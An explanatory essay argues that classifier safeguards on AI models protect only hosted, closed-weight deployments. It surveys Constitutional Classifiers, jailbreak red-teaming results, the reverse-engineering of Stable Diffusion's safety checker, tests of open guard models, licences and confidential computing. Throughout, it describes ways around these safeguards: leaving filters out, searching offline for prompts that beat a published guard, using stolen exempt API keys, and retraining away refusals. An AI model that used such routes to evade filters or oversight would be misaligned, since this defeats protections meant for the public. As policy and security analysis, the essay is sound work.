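# Why classifier safeguards protect only models whose weights stay closed and hosted

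## What a classifier safeguard is and where it runs

AI developers guard their strongest language models with classifier safeguards, separate programs that score a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. A classifier works only if whoever runs the model also chooses to run the classifier. It can therefore protect a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not once someone publishes, leaks or steals the model's weights.

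Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and whoever does this is the operator. The operator may be the developer, a cloud company, a firm with its own machines or a private person at home. The operator chooses all the software around the model, including any filters.

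A hosted model is one that people use through a service, such as a chat website or a programming interface, without receiving its weights. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, whatever the licence, and closed-weight if the developer keeps them private. A company can also host an open-weight model by running the downloaded weights as a service, and can add its own filter.

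### One request through a hosted service

When someone asks a hosted model how to purify a certain chemical, the request reaches the operator's servers with an account attached, and the service looks up what that account may do. Most accounts get the default filters, but a few get lighter ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lifts some of its blocks for vetted cybersecurity workers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and safeguards released with that model.

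An input classifier scores the prompt. If the score exceeds a threshold, the serving software refuses and the prompt never reaches the model. Otherwise the model starts computing a reply, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model may decline at this point because of its training.

An output classifier scores a reply token by token as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built theirs this way because users expect to see text as it is produced, which they couldn't if the check waited for the finished reply. If the score crosses the threshold partway through, the software stops the stream and the user gets an incomplete answer. The classifier only supplies the score, so ordinary code has to act on it, and that code can fail. In one of the team's tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after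 the classifier had flagged the content. A flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model instead.

After the model replies, the operator can still run slower checks on the logs. When Anthropic first deployed its classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it paired them with classification of past traffic, a bounty for people who report ways past the classifiers, and sharing of threat intelligence. Operators can also ban accounts. These measures matter because finding a way past a good filter takes many failed attempts, and on a hosted service each failure leaves a record under someone's account. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the method, gives the example of watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the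 classifiers if those users have found a way through.

Of these steps, only the model's own refusal is built into the weights. The account check, the classifiers, the logging and the code that cuts off the stream are software on the operator's machines, and a copy of the weights contains none of it.

### Why developers added filters to safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights by training it on harmful requests until it tends to decline them, and anyone who copies the weights also copies that tendency. A classifier has its own weights, so its operator can retrain, replace or remove it without changing the model it guards.

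Learned refusal works well against direct requests. With its production filters switched off and no special instructions, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of plainly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Learned refusal works much less well against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with safety training but no filter, blocked only 14% of the jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated to test it. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the gap between their results shows the direction of the difference clearly but not its exact size.

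A cleaner comparison comes from Sharma and colleagues, who replayed one sample of prompts from human attackers against several configurations. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time, and safety training brought this down to 14%. An input classifier on top cut it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. (The starting figure is low, the team suspects, because attackers had reworded their questions so far that the answers were often no longer harmful.)

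The evidence that more capable models are harder to trick is weak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097). Robustness seemed to depend mostly on how much effort a developer had put into defences.

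Classifiers are also quicker to update than the model itself. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can generate synthetic variants of it and train a new classifier on them without retraining and retesting the model.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. Their training starts from a list, which the company calls a constitution, that describes in ordinary language which kinds of content to allow and which to block. Anthropic gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed categories matter as much as the blocked ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would probably also block many harmless chemistry questions, such as those from students doing homework.

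Sharma and colleagues had a language model without harmlessness training write prompts across all the categories, then write both harmful and harmless replies. They expanded this data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and added attacks generated by another model and harmless queries from contractors. They then trained two language models on the combined data, one to score prompts and one to score replies. At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will count as harmful, given only the part produced so far. Training penalises the gap between that estimate and the finished reply's label, summed over every position, which pushes the classifier to raise its score as early as the text allows.

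The January 2025 paper describes two systems, which accounts of it often treat as one. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000. Of these, 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They sought a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. None of them got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a commercial product.

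The team is particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their toy model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate their most successful participant achieved. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the team offers the toy model only as an illustration.

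The second, more practical system used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, and was tested against automated attacks instead of human ones. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic reports as statistically insignificant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The system required 23.7% more computing.

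The public then tested a demo with eight chemical-weapons questions. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. The demo held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than attacking a live service in two respects: an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas the operator of a live service could have patched them.

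Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The 2025 output classifier scored replies without their prompts, but some replies look harmless on their own. The new "exchange" classifier scores the prompt and reply together. Running it on every exchange would take a lot of computation, so a linear probe checks each one first. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model already produces while generating text. For the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high, the exchange classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

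A probe is separate from the model, even though it takes its input from inside the model. The operator's software holds the probe's parameters, separately from the model's weights, along with the code that acts on the probe's score. The model runs just as well without the probe or that code.

In a trial, the system ran on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports roughly 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in refusals. The saving in computation looks solid. The 87% is a bit generous because it is measured from the original paper's figure of 0.38 points. In the new paper's table, a retuned version of the 2025 design refuses 0.073% of traffic, and going from that to 0.05% is a much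 smaller drop.

In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack answered all eight. Testers of the 2025 design found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce three or four in 198,000. The drop is encouraging, though it could be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

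Anthropic has since extended the design beyond weapons of mass destruction. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, a probe screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity work and sends what it flags to a trained classifier. Three outside firms attacked these cyber filters before release. One spent roughly 100 hours and completed a single task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work on other tasks. The second spent about 16 hours and the third ran an automated attacker, but neither completed any tasks. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judges that several protections, including real-time classifiers and security against theft of the weights, together leave the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible". In September 2026, Anthropic set Claude Fable 5.1's filters to block the same risky cyber exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities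 in source code.

### How long a hosted filter holds out

Most of these numbers come from the company that built the filters. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested several developers' systems, measured how much expert time it took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public. The later system took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. Once found, both attacks worked about equally well.

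The institute doesn't name the two systems, and it credits the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring of the kind Anthropic uses, and faster repair of known vulnerabilities. So the factor of 40 can't be attributed to classifiers alone. That figure is also for the best-defended subject. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of request, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

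The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report of none. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the institute's report covers models released up to October 2025 and Anthropic's trial of the new system began that December. The testers also differed, and the footnote about the intermediate version suggests that this matters a lot. It seems safest to assume that a good filter adds hours of skilled work to an attack, which a determined expert can do and most novices probably can't. A hosted service can add to that work by banning the account or retraining the classifier while the attack is still under way.

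All of these figures for filter strength come from hosted systems, where testers had to send their prompts to a server and could reach the model only through the developer's software.

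## Why a filter does not bind someone who holds the weights

Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't need the developer's servers. They can run the model on another machine with other software, and then there is no filter to get past. The argument has three premises:

1. A filter is a separate computation from the model, and its verdict has an effect only if the serving software acts on it.
2. The operator chooses the serving software.
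3. Anyone who holds the weights can become an operator.

Therefore a holder of the weights can run the model without the filter, and the model loses none of its capability.

### The model and its wrapper

Call the model M. Given a prompt x, it produces a reply, M(x). Call the filter F, counting as part of it the code that acts on its scores. The hosted system is M with F wrapped around it, written F(M), and users of the service only ever reach F(M). For any prompt x:

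F(M)(x) = M(x) if the prompt and the reply both score below their thresholds, and a refusal otherwise.

(Some services send a flagged prompt to a weaker model instead of refusing. The user still doesn't get M(x).)

Every answer that F(M) gives is therefore one that M would have given, and F can only withhold some of M's answers. F only checks M's replies, so M can run without it. A person who holds M can then get every answer the filtered system gives, plus those it withholds.

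Holding M's weights gives a person no reason to run F. If they want the answers F withholds, running it defeats their purpose. If they ask only harmless questions, F at best returns what M would have returned anyway, and it uses extra computing power and sometimes refuses by mistake. A company that offers M to customers through a chat window may still want a filter because of the law, its reputation or the customers' safety. But those customers don't hold the weights, so the company is running a hosted service of its own.

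The "capability" in the conclusion refers only to what M itself can do. A commercial chat service may also include a search engine or tools for running code, which someone who holds the weights would have to replace. Lacking those tools is a real loss, but leaving out the filter doesn't cause it.

### Defeating a filter and leaving it out

Getting past a good filter takes hours of skilled work, and on a hosted service the failed attempts are logged under the user's account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter, which doesn't take that skill. Their prompts never reach the classifier, so the developer has no flagged exchanges to investigate, no account to ban and no new jailbreak to learn from.

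It also makes the quality of the filter irrelevant, since a better classifier slows down only the people who have to go through it.

Even a developer that publishes its own weights accepts this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. They list restrictions on API inputs and outputs among the measures that require the developer to control the interface between users and the model, and they say that releasing the weights gives up that control. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

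In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call input and output filters "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models" but also "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". They leave filters off their list of 16 open problems because of the paper's scope. They count a safeguard as having "distinct implications" for open-weight models only if it applies to open-weight releases and users can't trivially disable it. Output filters fail the second condition, and the team adds that closed models use them too. They say explicitly that the measures they leave out may still be crucial.

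In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes once someone strips its safeguards. They sort safeguards by how much control over deployment each one needs. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse, control it from outside with content filters, probes or a second model that edits suspicious outputs, or restrict who gets access. Once the weights are public, they argue, access rules no longer apply, and outside controls fail because malicious users can reach the model directly. The remaining safeguards are the limits on what the model knows and its training to refuse. People can disable learned safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

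Neither team ran an experiment to show that someone who holds the weights can leave out a filter. Such an experiment would probably add little, because the conclusion follows from the three premises and can be false only if at least one of them is false.

### Probes and the claim that a filter is separate

A model computes its activations whether or not a probe reads them, so activation probes, like the one in Anthropic's newer system, don't refute premise 1. They look like the best counterexample because they take their input from inside the model. Storing a probe's parameters in the same file as the weights wouldn't help, since the operator's code determines which numbers in the file are used. Dombrowski and colleagues class probes together with content filters. Their example is a probe that detects scheming, meaning a model that secretly works against its operators, but a probe for weapons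 questions has the same structure.

To make premise 1 false, a developer would have to build a check that M can't run without, perhaps by training M so that it never forms the harmful answer. Developers do try this, but the resulting safeguard is in the weights, and its strength depends on how much further training it can withstand.

The same reasoning applies to other things that operators add during inference. Hosted services can attach watermarks or metadata that mark a model's output as machine-made, but Tse and colleagues point out that someone who runs the weights locally can leave them out.

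### Licences and the operator's freedom to choose

Since operators choose their own software, a developer could try to restrict that choice by contract. Some licences for open-weight models already forbid certain uses. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, prohibits surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits licences of this type with advancing the public interest. These clauses restrict what people do with a model, but a clause requiring a filter would have to restrict which software they run it with.

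California law has something close to a licence that requires a filter. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe the state's AI Transparency Act, which requires AI providers to build hidden marks into generated content so that others can identify it. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A licence could require a classifier in the same way.

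Henderson and Lemley doubt that such terms have much legal force. A licence normally depends on the licensor owning a copyright, and they argue that model weights probably can't be copyrighted, so there may be nothing to license. Even as an ordinary contract, the terms bind at most the people who deal with the company. As of late 2024, no model maker had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its terms. The only enforcement Henderson and Lemley found was account suspension, which doesn't stop someone who runs the model at home.

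Even if the contract held, a provider would struggle to fulfil the purpose of a deadline like California's. The 96 hours start when the provider learns of a violation, and it has few ways to learn of one after publishing the weights. Revoking the licence doesn't delete the file. According to Tse and colleagues, modified versions that people upload to sharing platforms don't reliably keep the original's terms, and someone who steals the weights has never agreed to any terms.

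Henderson and Lemley call the enforceability of these terms under American law questionable, but they don't call the terms void. A clause requiring a filter would probably influence firms with lawyers and a reputation to protect, which is useful because those firms may serve a lot of people. It would do very little to stop a person who wants help with a weapon and is already prepared to break much more serious laws. Henderson and Lemley would rather see legislation draw the line between good and bad uses than leave it to private contracts. A law requiring filters could apply to operators who never signed a contract, but someone would still have to find out what was running on a private machine.

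### Holders who cannot run the model

Only premise 3 can be false. Running a model's weights takes code that matches the model's design and enough hardware to hold them.

The code needed to run a published model is rarely an obstacle, because developers want people to use the model. In the framework by Tse and colleagues, even the least skilled group of potential attackers can rely on existing inference software. But someone who steals the weights of a model whose design was never published may also have to steal or reconstruct the code.

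Serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier, the risk of deliberate misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They add that this barrier weakens because a capable team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. People who can't run a model themselves may also find a host who runs it without a filter.

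Even where premise 3 fails, the filter protects no one. A person who can't afford the machines to run M couldn't run it if F didn't exist either, and if the machines get cheaper, that person can run M without the filter. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorised hardware would be a real exception, because having the file would no longer be enough to run M, but nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of the largest models.

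### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a safety checker, a separate model that examined each finished picture before the user saw it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the published code to work out how the checker operated.

The checker turns the picture into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give similar vectors to pictures and the captions that fit them. It compares this vector with 17 fixed ones, each representing an unwanted concept. If the similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker blacks out the picture. Three more vectors represent children, and if the picture's vector is close to any of them, the checker slightly lowers the thresholds for the other 17.

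In the notation above, the generator is M and the checker is part of F, which runs only after M has finished. The release history shows that the checker was optional. Stability AI announced a limited release to researchers on 10 August and released the model to the public 12 days later. The researchers' version had no checker until three days before the public release, so people had already been using the model without it.

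Rando and colleagues were mostly worried about developers who would build applications on the model and trust the checker to keep them safe. Stability AI had published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. The team ran a long list of words through CLIP to find matches and recovered 15 of the 17 exactly, with about a minute of computation on one graphics card. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the checker ignored violence and gore. It also blocked harmless pictures. When the team asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures, but it blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz. Someone with innocent purposes who keeps running into such errors has a reason to leave the checker out.

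The team recommended documenting safety filters openly, so that developers can see what the filters miss and add to them. It also thought that removing sexual material from the training data would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter. That seems right for people who hold the weights, because the training data shapes the model itself.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The people making these images had altered the models themselves, so a missing checker is at most part of the explanation, but a checker that runs only if the user wants it to was never likely to stop them. Licences haven't stopped misuse either. Models like Stable Diffusion almost always come with terms that prohibit making sexual images of real people without their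 consent, but Henderson and Lemley found no model maker that had sued anyone for breaking those terms. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that used open models to make such images.

### Guard models that anyone can attach

Several developers now publish guard models, which are separate open-weight classifiers that deployers can use to screen another model's traffic. Meta's Llama Guard checks prompts and replies against a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content violates it, so a deployer can change the rules by editing the policy. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence against a protected group, and returns a score for how likely the answer is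 yes. The deployer picks the cutoff. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

The makers acknowledge how little they control. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says developers decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts, which comes close to stating premises 1 and 2. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company doesn't offer Shieldstral as a service, so it works only where a deployer has installed it.

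Guard models mainly help operators who want a filter and don't have one. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out that most closed models offered through an API include some protection, such as content filters. A developer who builds on an open model has to assemble safety tools from a field with few common standards. Guard models especially help small companies that couldn't train a classifier themselves. OpenAI has also written ready-made policies for services used by teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that guards help prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers. These benefits mostly go to people using somebody else's service, where a filter can work.

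How well the published guards work is another matter, at least in biology. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post from a company that makes software for biologists, reports a test of six of them on 33 dangerous requests and 40 legitimate research tasks. These are the results for four of the guards:

| Guard model | Dangerous requests caught | Legitimate tasks refused |
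|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest cutoff tested | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 appears to perform best on the dangerous requests, but it used its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times on legitimate research and only 3 times on real threats. It usually flagged the threats as misuse of code instead. Shieldstral rated the legitimate tasks as more dangerous than the threats on average, so no cutoff could have fixed it.

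This was a small test on LatchBio's own benchmark, and the company concedes that some of the guards had not been trained for this kind of biological material. Outsiders also can't compare the results directly with the filters on closed models, because they can see that a service refused but not which layer was responsible. Still, a deployer who attaches one of these guards to a strong open model shouldn't expect much protection against a competent request about pathogens.

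Publishing a guard also lets attackers study it. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that this would make it easier to develop ways around classifiers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, explains that attackers can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts until some get through. With a copy of the guard, they can do this on their own machines, where the service can't see the failed attempts, and then use the prompts that worked against any service that relies on the same guard. That service loses much of the advantage of being hosted, even if its main model never left its servers.

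The damage could extend to closed models, because attacks that people develop on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of a tool it uses internally, so practice attacking the open version might conceivably help someone attack the internal one.

Some of the experts Nolan interviewed thought the release was worthwhile anyway. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain, followed by defences that are hard to get around because so many people had tested them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that determined attackers will probably succeed regardless. He and his colleagues had recently found, by accident, a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He thought published guards were useful against less determined attackers. The Stable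 Diffusion case gives some support to publishing, since keeping the list of concepts secret added almost no security and kept honest developers from knowing what was on it. These arguments all concern attacks on services that run a guard. Someone who already has the model's weights gains nothing from studying the guard, because they don't have to run it.

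## Who can switch the filter off under each form of access

Keeping a model's weights closed and hosting the model are separate decisions. A bank could run a closed model in its own data centre, where the developer sees nothing, and a cloud company could serve an open-weight model behind a strict filter. In both cases, whoever controls inference decides whether the filter runs.

A closed model can still run without any filter, which arguments about release often miss. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects the choice between open and closed and proposes tiers of release, in which developers open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. Those tiers determine who can get the weights, but they don't ensure that a closed model runs with a filter. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, quotes an extreme case from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,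 who thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry.

| Form of access | Who could leave the filter out | Who would notice | Who could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, through its own tests and logs | The developer |
| Closed model served by a cloud partner | Whichever company runs the serving software | That company, and the developer if it gets logs or runs tests | That company, under pressure from the developer |
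| Closed weights on a customer's premises | The customer, unless the installation is locked | Perhaps nobody outside | The customer |
| Weights locked in secure hardware | Whoever approves the software | Whoever holds the decryption key | The key holder, by refusing the key to other software |
| Open-weight model at a commercial host | The host | The host, and outsiders who test it | The host |
| Open-weight model on the user's machines | The user | Nobody else | The user |
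| Vetted customer of a hosted model | The developer, for that customer | The developer, if it monitors the account | The developer |
| Developer's internal use | Staff with enough access | The developer's internal monitoring | The developer |

### The developer's own service

A developer can lose the filter on its own service by accident. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which sets out the protections for Claude Opus 4, says that if the output classifiers go down, the service can either return an error or keep answering without them. Anthropic would treat answering without them as worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available, presumably because nobody would need a jailbreak. It expects such failures to be rare and tests whether its safeguards work consistently across its products.

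The developer can also change a hosted service for everyone at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that can switch off a hosted model can also restore a missing filter for every user, but it can do neither for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

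Some customers have legitimate reasons to request content that a classifier blocks, and Anthropic lets some of them use its models without the real-time classifiers. Its staff vet each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects its own systems. Because the weights stay on the servers, Anthropic can end an exemption at any time.

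Anyone who steals an exempt customer's API key, the secret code that the customer's software uses to reach the model, can also use the model without the filter. Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use the model and pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially on markets that sell keys from exempt organisations. It considers misuse through stolen keys unlikely, a judgement it doesn't support with published figures.

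Developers also run their own models without filters. Anthropic's testers, for instance, judge jailbreaks by comparison with a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Staff with access to such a model don't need a jailbreak, and the company could detect their misuse only through its internal controls.

### Closed models on other companies' machines

Developers also sell closed models through cloud partners. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to document how its models would meet the same safeguard standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. The company documented this internally and kept the details confidential, so outsiders can't tell who runs the classifiers there. If the partner runs them, the developer must rely on a contract, shared logs and its own test prompts. If the partner holds readable weights, thieves also have another place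 to steal them from.

Some customers want even more separation from the developer. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports a plan to offer Google's closed Gemini models on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service run mostly by local partners for companies and public bodies in Europe and elsewhere. The partner can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block software updates. As of November 2026, Google had given no launch date for Gemini on the service.

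Blocking updates gives the partner less power than deleting the filter would, since it might still be stuck with the classifier that came with the installation. But when someone finds a new jailbreak, Google couldn't be sure of getting a retrained classifier onto those machines, and during a disconnection it couldn't watch for repeated attempts or switch the model off. Keeping the filter effective over time would therefore depend largely on the partner.

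Gemini already runs on customers' own premises through another product, Google Distributed Cloud. The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports that Indian organisations can run it entirely within their own infrastructure, with the supporting services cut off from the public internet. The weights are still closed, but the developer doesn't host the model. If the customer can alter the serving software, it can remove the filter without anyone outside finding out. To prevent this, the developer has to lock the software, the weights or both.

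### Locking the weights inside secure hardware

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt then sits in memory as plain text. A machine must also decrypt a model's weights to compute with them, and its administrator can then ordinarily copy them.

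Confidential computing uses processors that keep part of their memory encrypted and closed even to the administrator. A developer could use it to enforce a filter on a customer's machine like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the customer the encrypted file and keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine loads the serving software into protected memory, and the processor computes a short fingerprint of that software.
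3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only the protected memory can read.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside that memory and starts answering prompts.

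The filter has to be part of the software in step 2. If the customer deletes the filter, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. In the notation used earlier, the customer has an encrypted copy of M but can run only F(M).

Suppliers are starting to build this for weights. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, in which a file alongside the model states the conditions for releasing it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes the intended use: a company keeps sensitive records on its own machines, and the model's provider wants only an approved application to use the weights. The work is at an early stage, and *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence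 instead of attestations from real chips.

Apple has gone further in practice, though it is protecting user data rather than model weights. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, and in June 2026 Apple announced its extension to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) explains that Apple keeps control of the software on Google's machines because Apple devices accept only software that the company has cryptographically approved. Google could run other software, but iPhones would not send it any data. To enforce a filter on another company's machines, a developer would similarly have to withhold the weights from any machine running unapproved software.

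Most commercial confidential-computing products protect the customer's data. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) describes a preview of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which hides prompts and tuning data even from the infrastructure operator. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, offers attestation and plans to extend protected memory across the processors and the links between them on NVIDIA's Rubin hardware, due on its cloud in late 2026. This matters for large models because they have to be spread over many chips. In CoreWeave's design the customer holds the keys, and a customer who holds the key to the weights can approve software without a filter.

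Privacy also makes misuse harder to notice. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added confidential computing to a hosted product so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. It plans to publish the serving software so auditors can confirm nothing leaks. A classifier could still block prompts inside the protected memory, but the developer wouldn't have the logs it uses to investigate failed jailbreaks. If customers accepted it, the developer could program the system to send out limited information, such as a count of flagged prompts.

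Locking the weights also requires a chip that does not reveal its secrets to someone who owns the machine, has months to work on it and can attach instruments to the circuit board. The approved software must have no bug that leaks the weights. Attestation shows only which program is running, so it does not detect a poor filter in an approved program. The developer also needs a way to cut off a customer, such as keys that expire, which is awkward if the customer wants to run the model offline for a year. I expect these limits to matter less with a regulated bank than with a hostile government.

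### What it takes to run a large open model

A user who runs an open-weight model on their own machines controls the whole setup, including whether a safety classifier runs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of widely used serving software, gives one command that starts Kimi K3, the largest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its options divide the model among eight processors, speed up loading and handle tool use, but none of them adds a safety classifier.

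The remaining obstacle is hardware, mainly memory. Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all the parameters because the next token may need different ones.

NVIDIA's catalogue page *GLM-5.2* lists the model at 744 billion parameters, while SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* (2026) reports about 753 billion from the published file. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up 372 or 377 gigabytes. Z.AI published them at 16 bits, about 1.5 terabytes, so someone has to compress them first, which usually reduces quality somewhat. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so its weights need the same space.

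NVIDIA (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which would take up 1,400 GB at exactly 4 bits each. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the actual files at 1,561 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision.

The prices below come from Hyperstack and GMI Cloud. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs* lists an NVIDIA H100 processor at $2.00 an hour and the larger H200 at $2.60. A standard server holds eight of either.

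| Model | Weights | Servers | Total memory | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 372 GB | One with H100s | 640 GB | $16 |
| GLM-5.2 at 8 bits | 744 GB | One with H200s | 1,128 GB | About $21 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 GB | Two with H200s | 2,256 GB | About $42 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,561 GB | Four with H100s | 2,560 GB | $64 |

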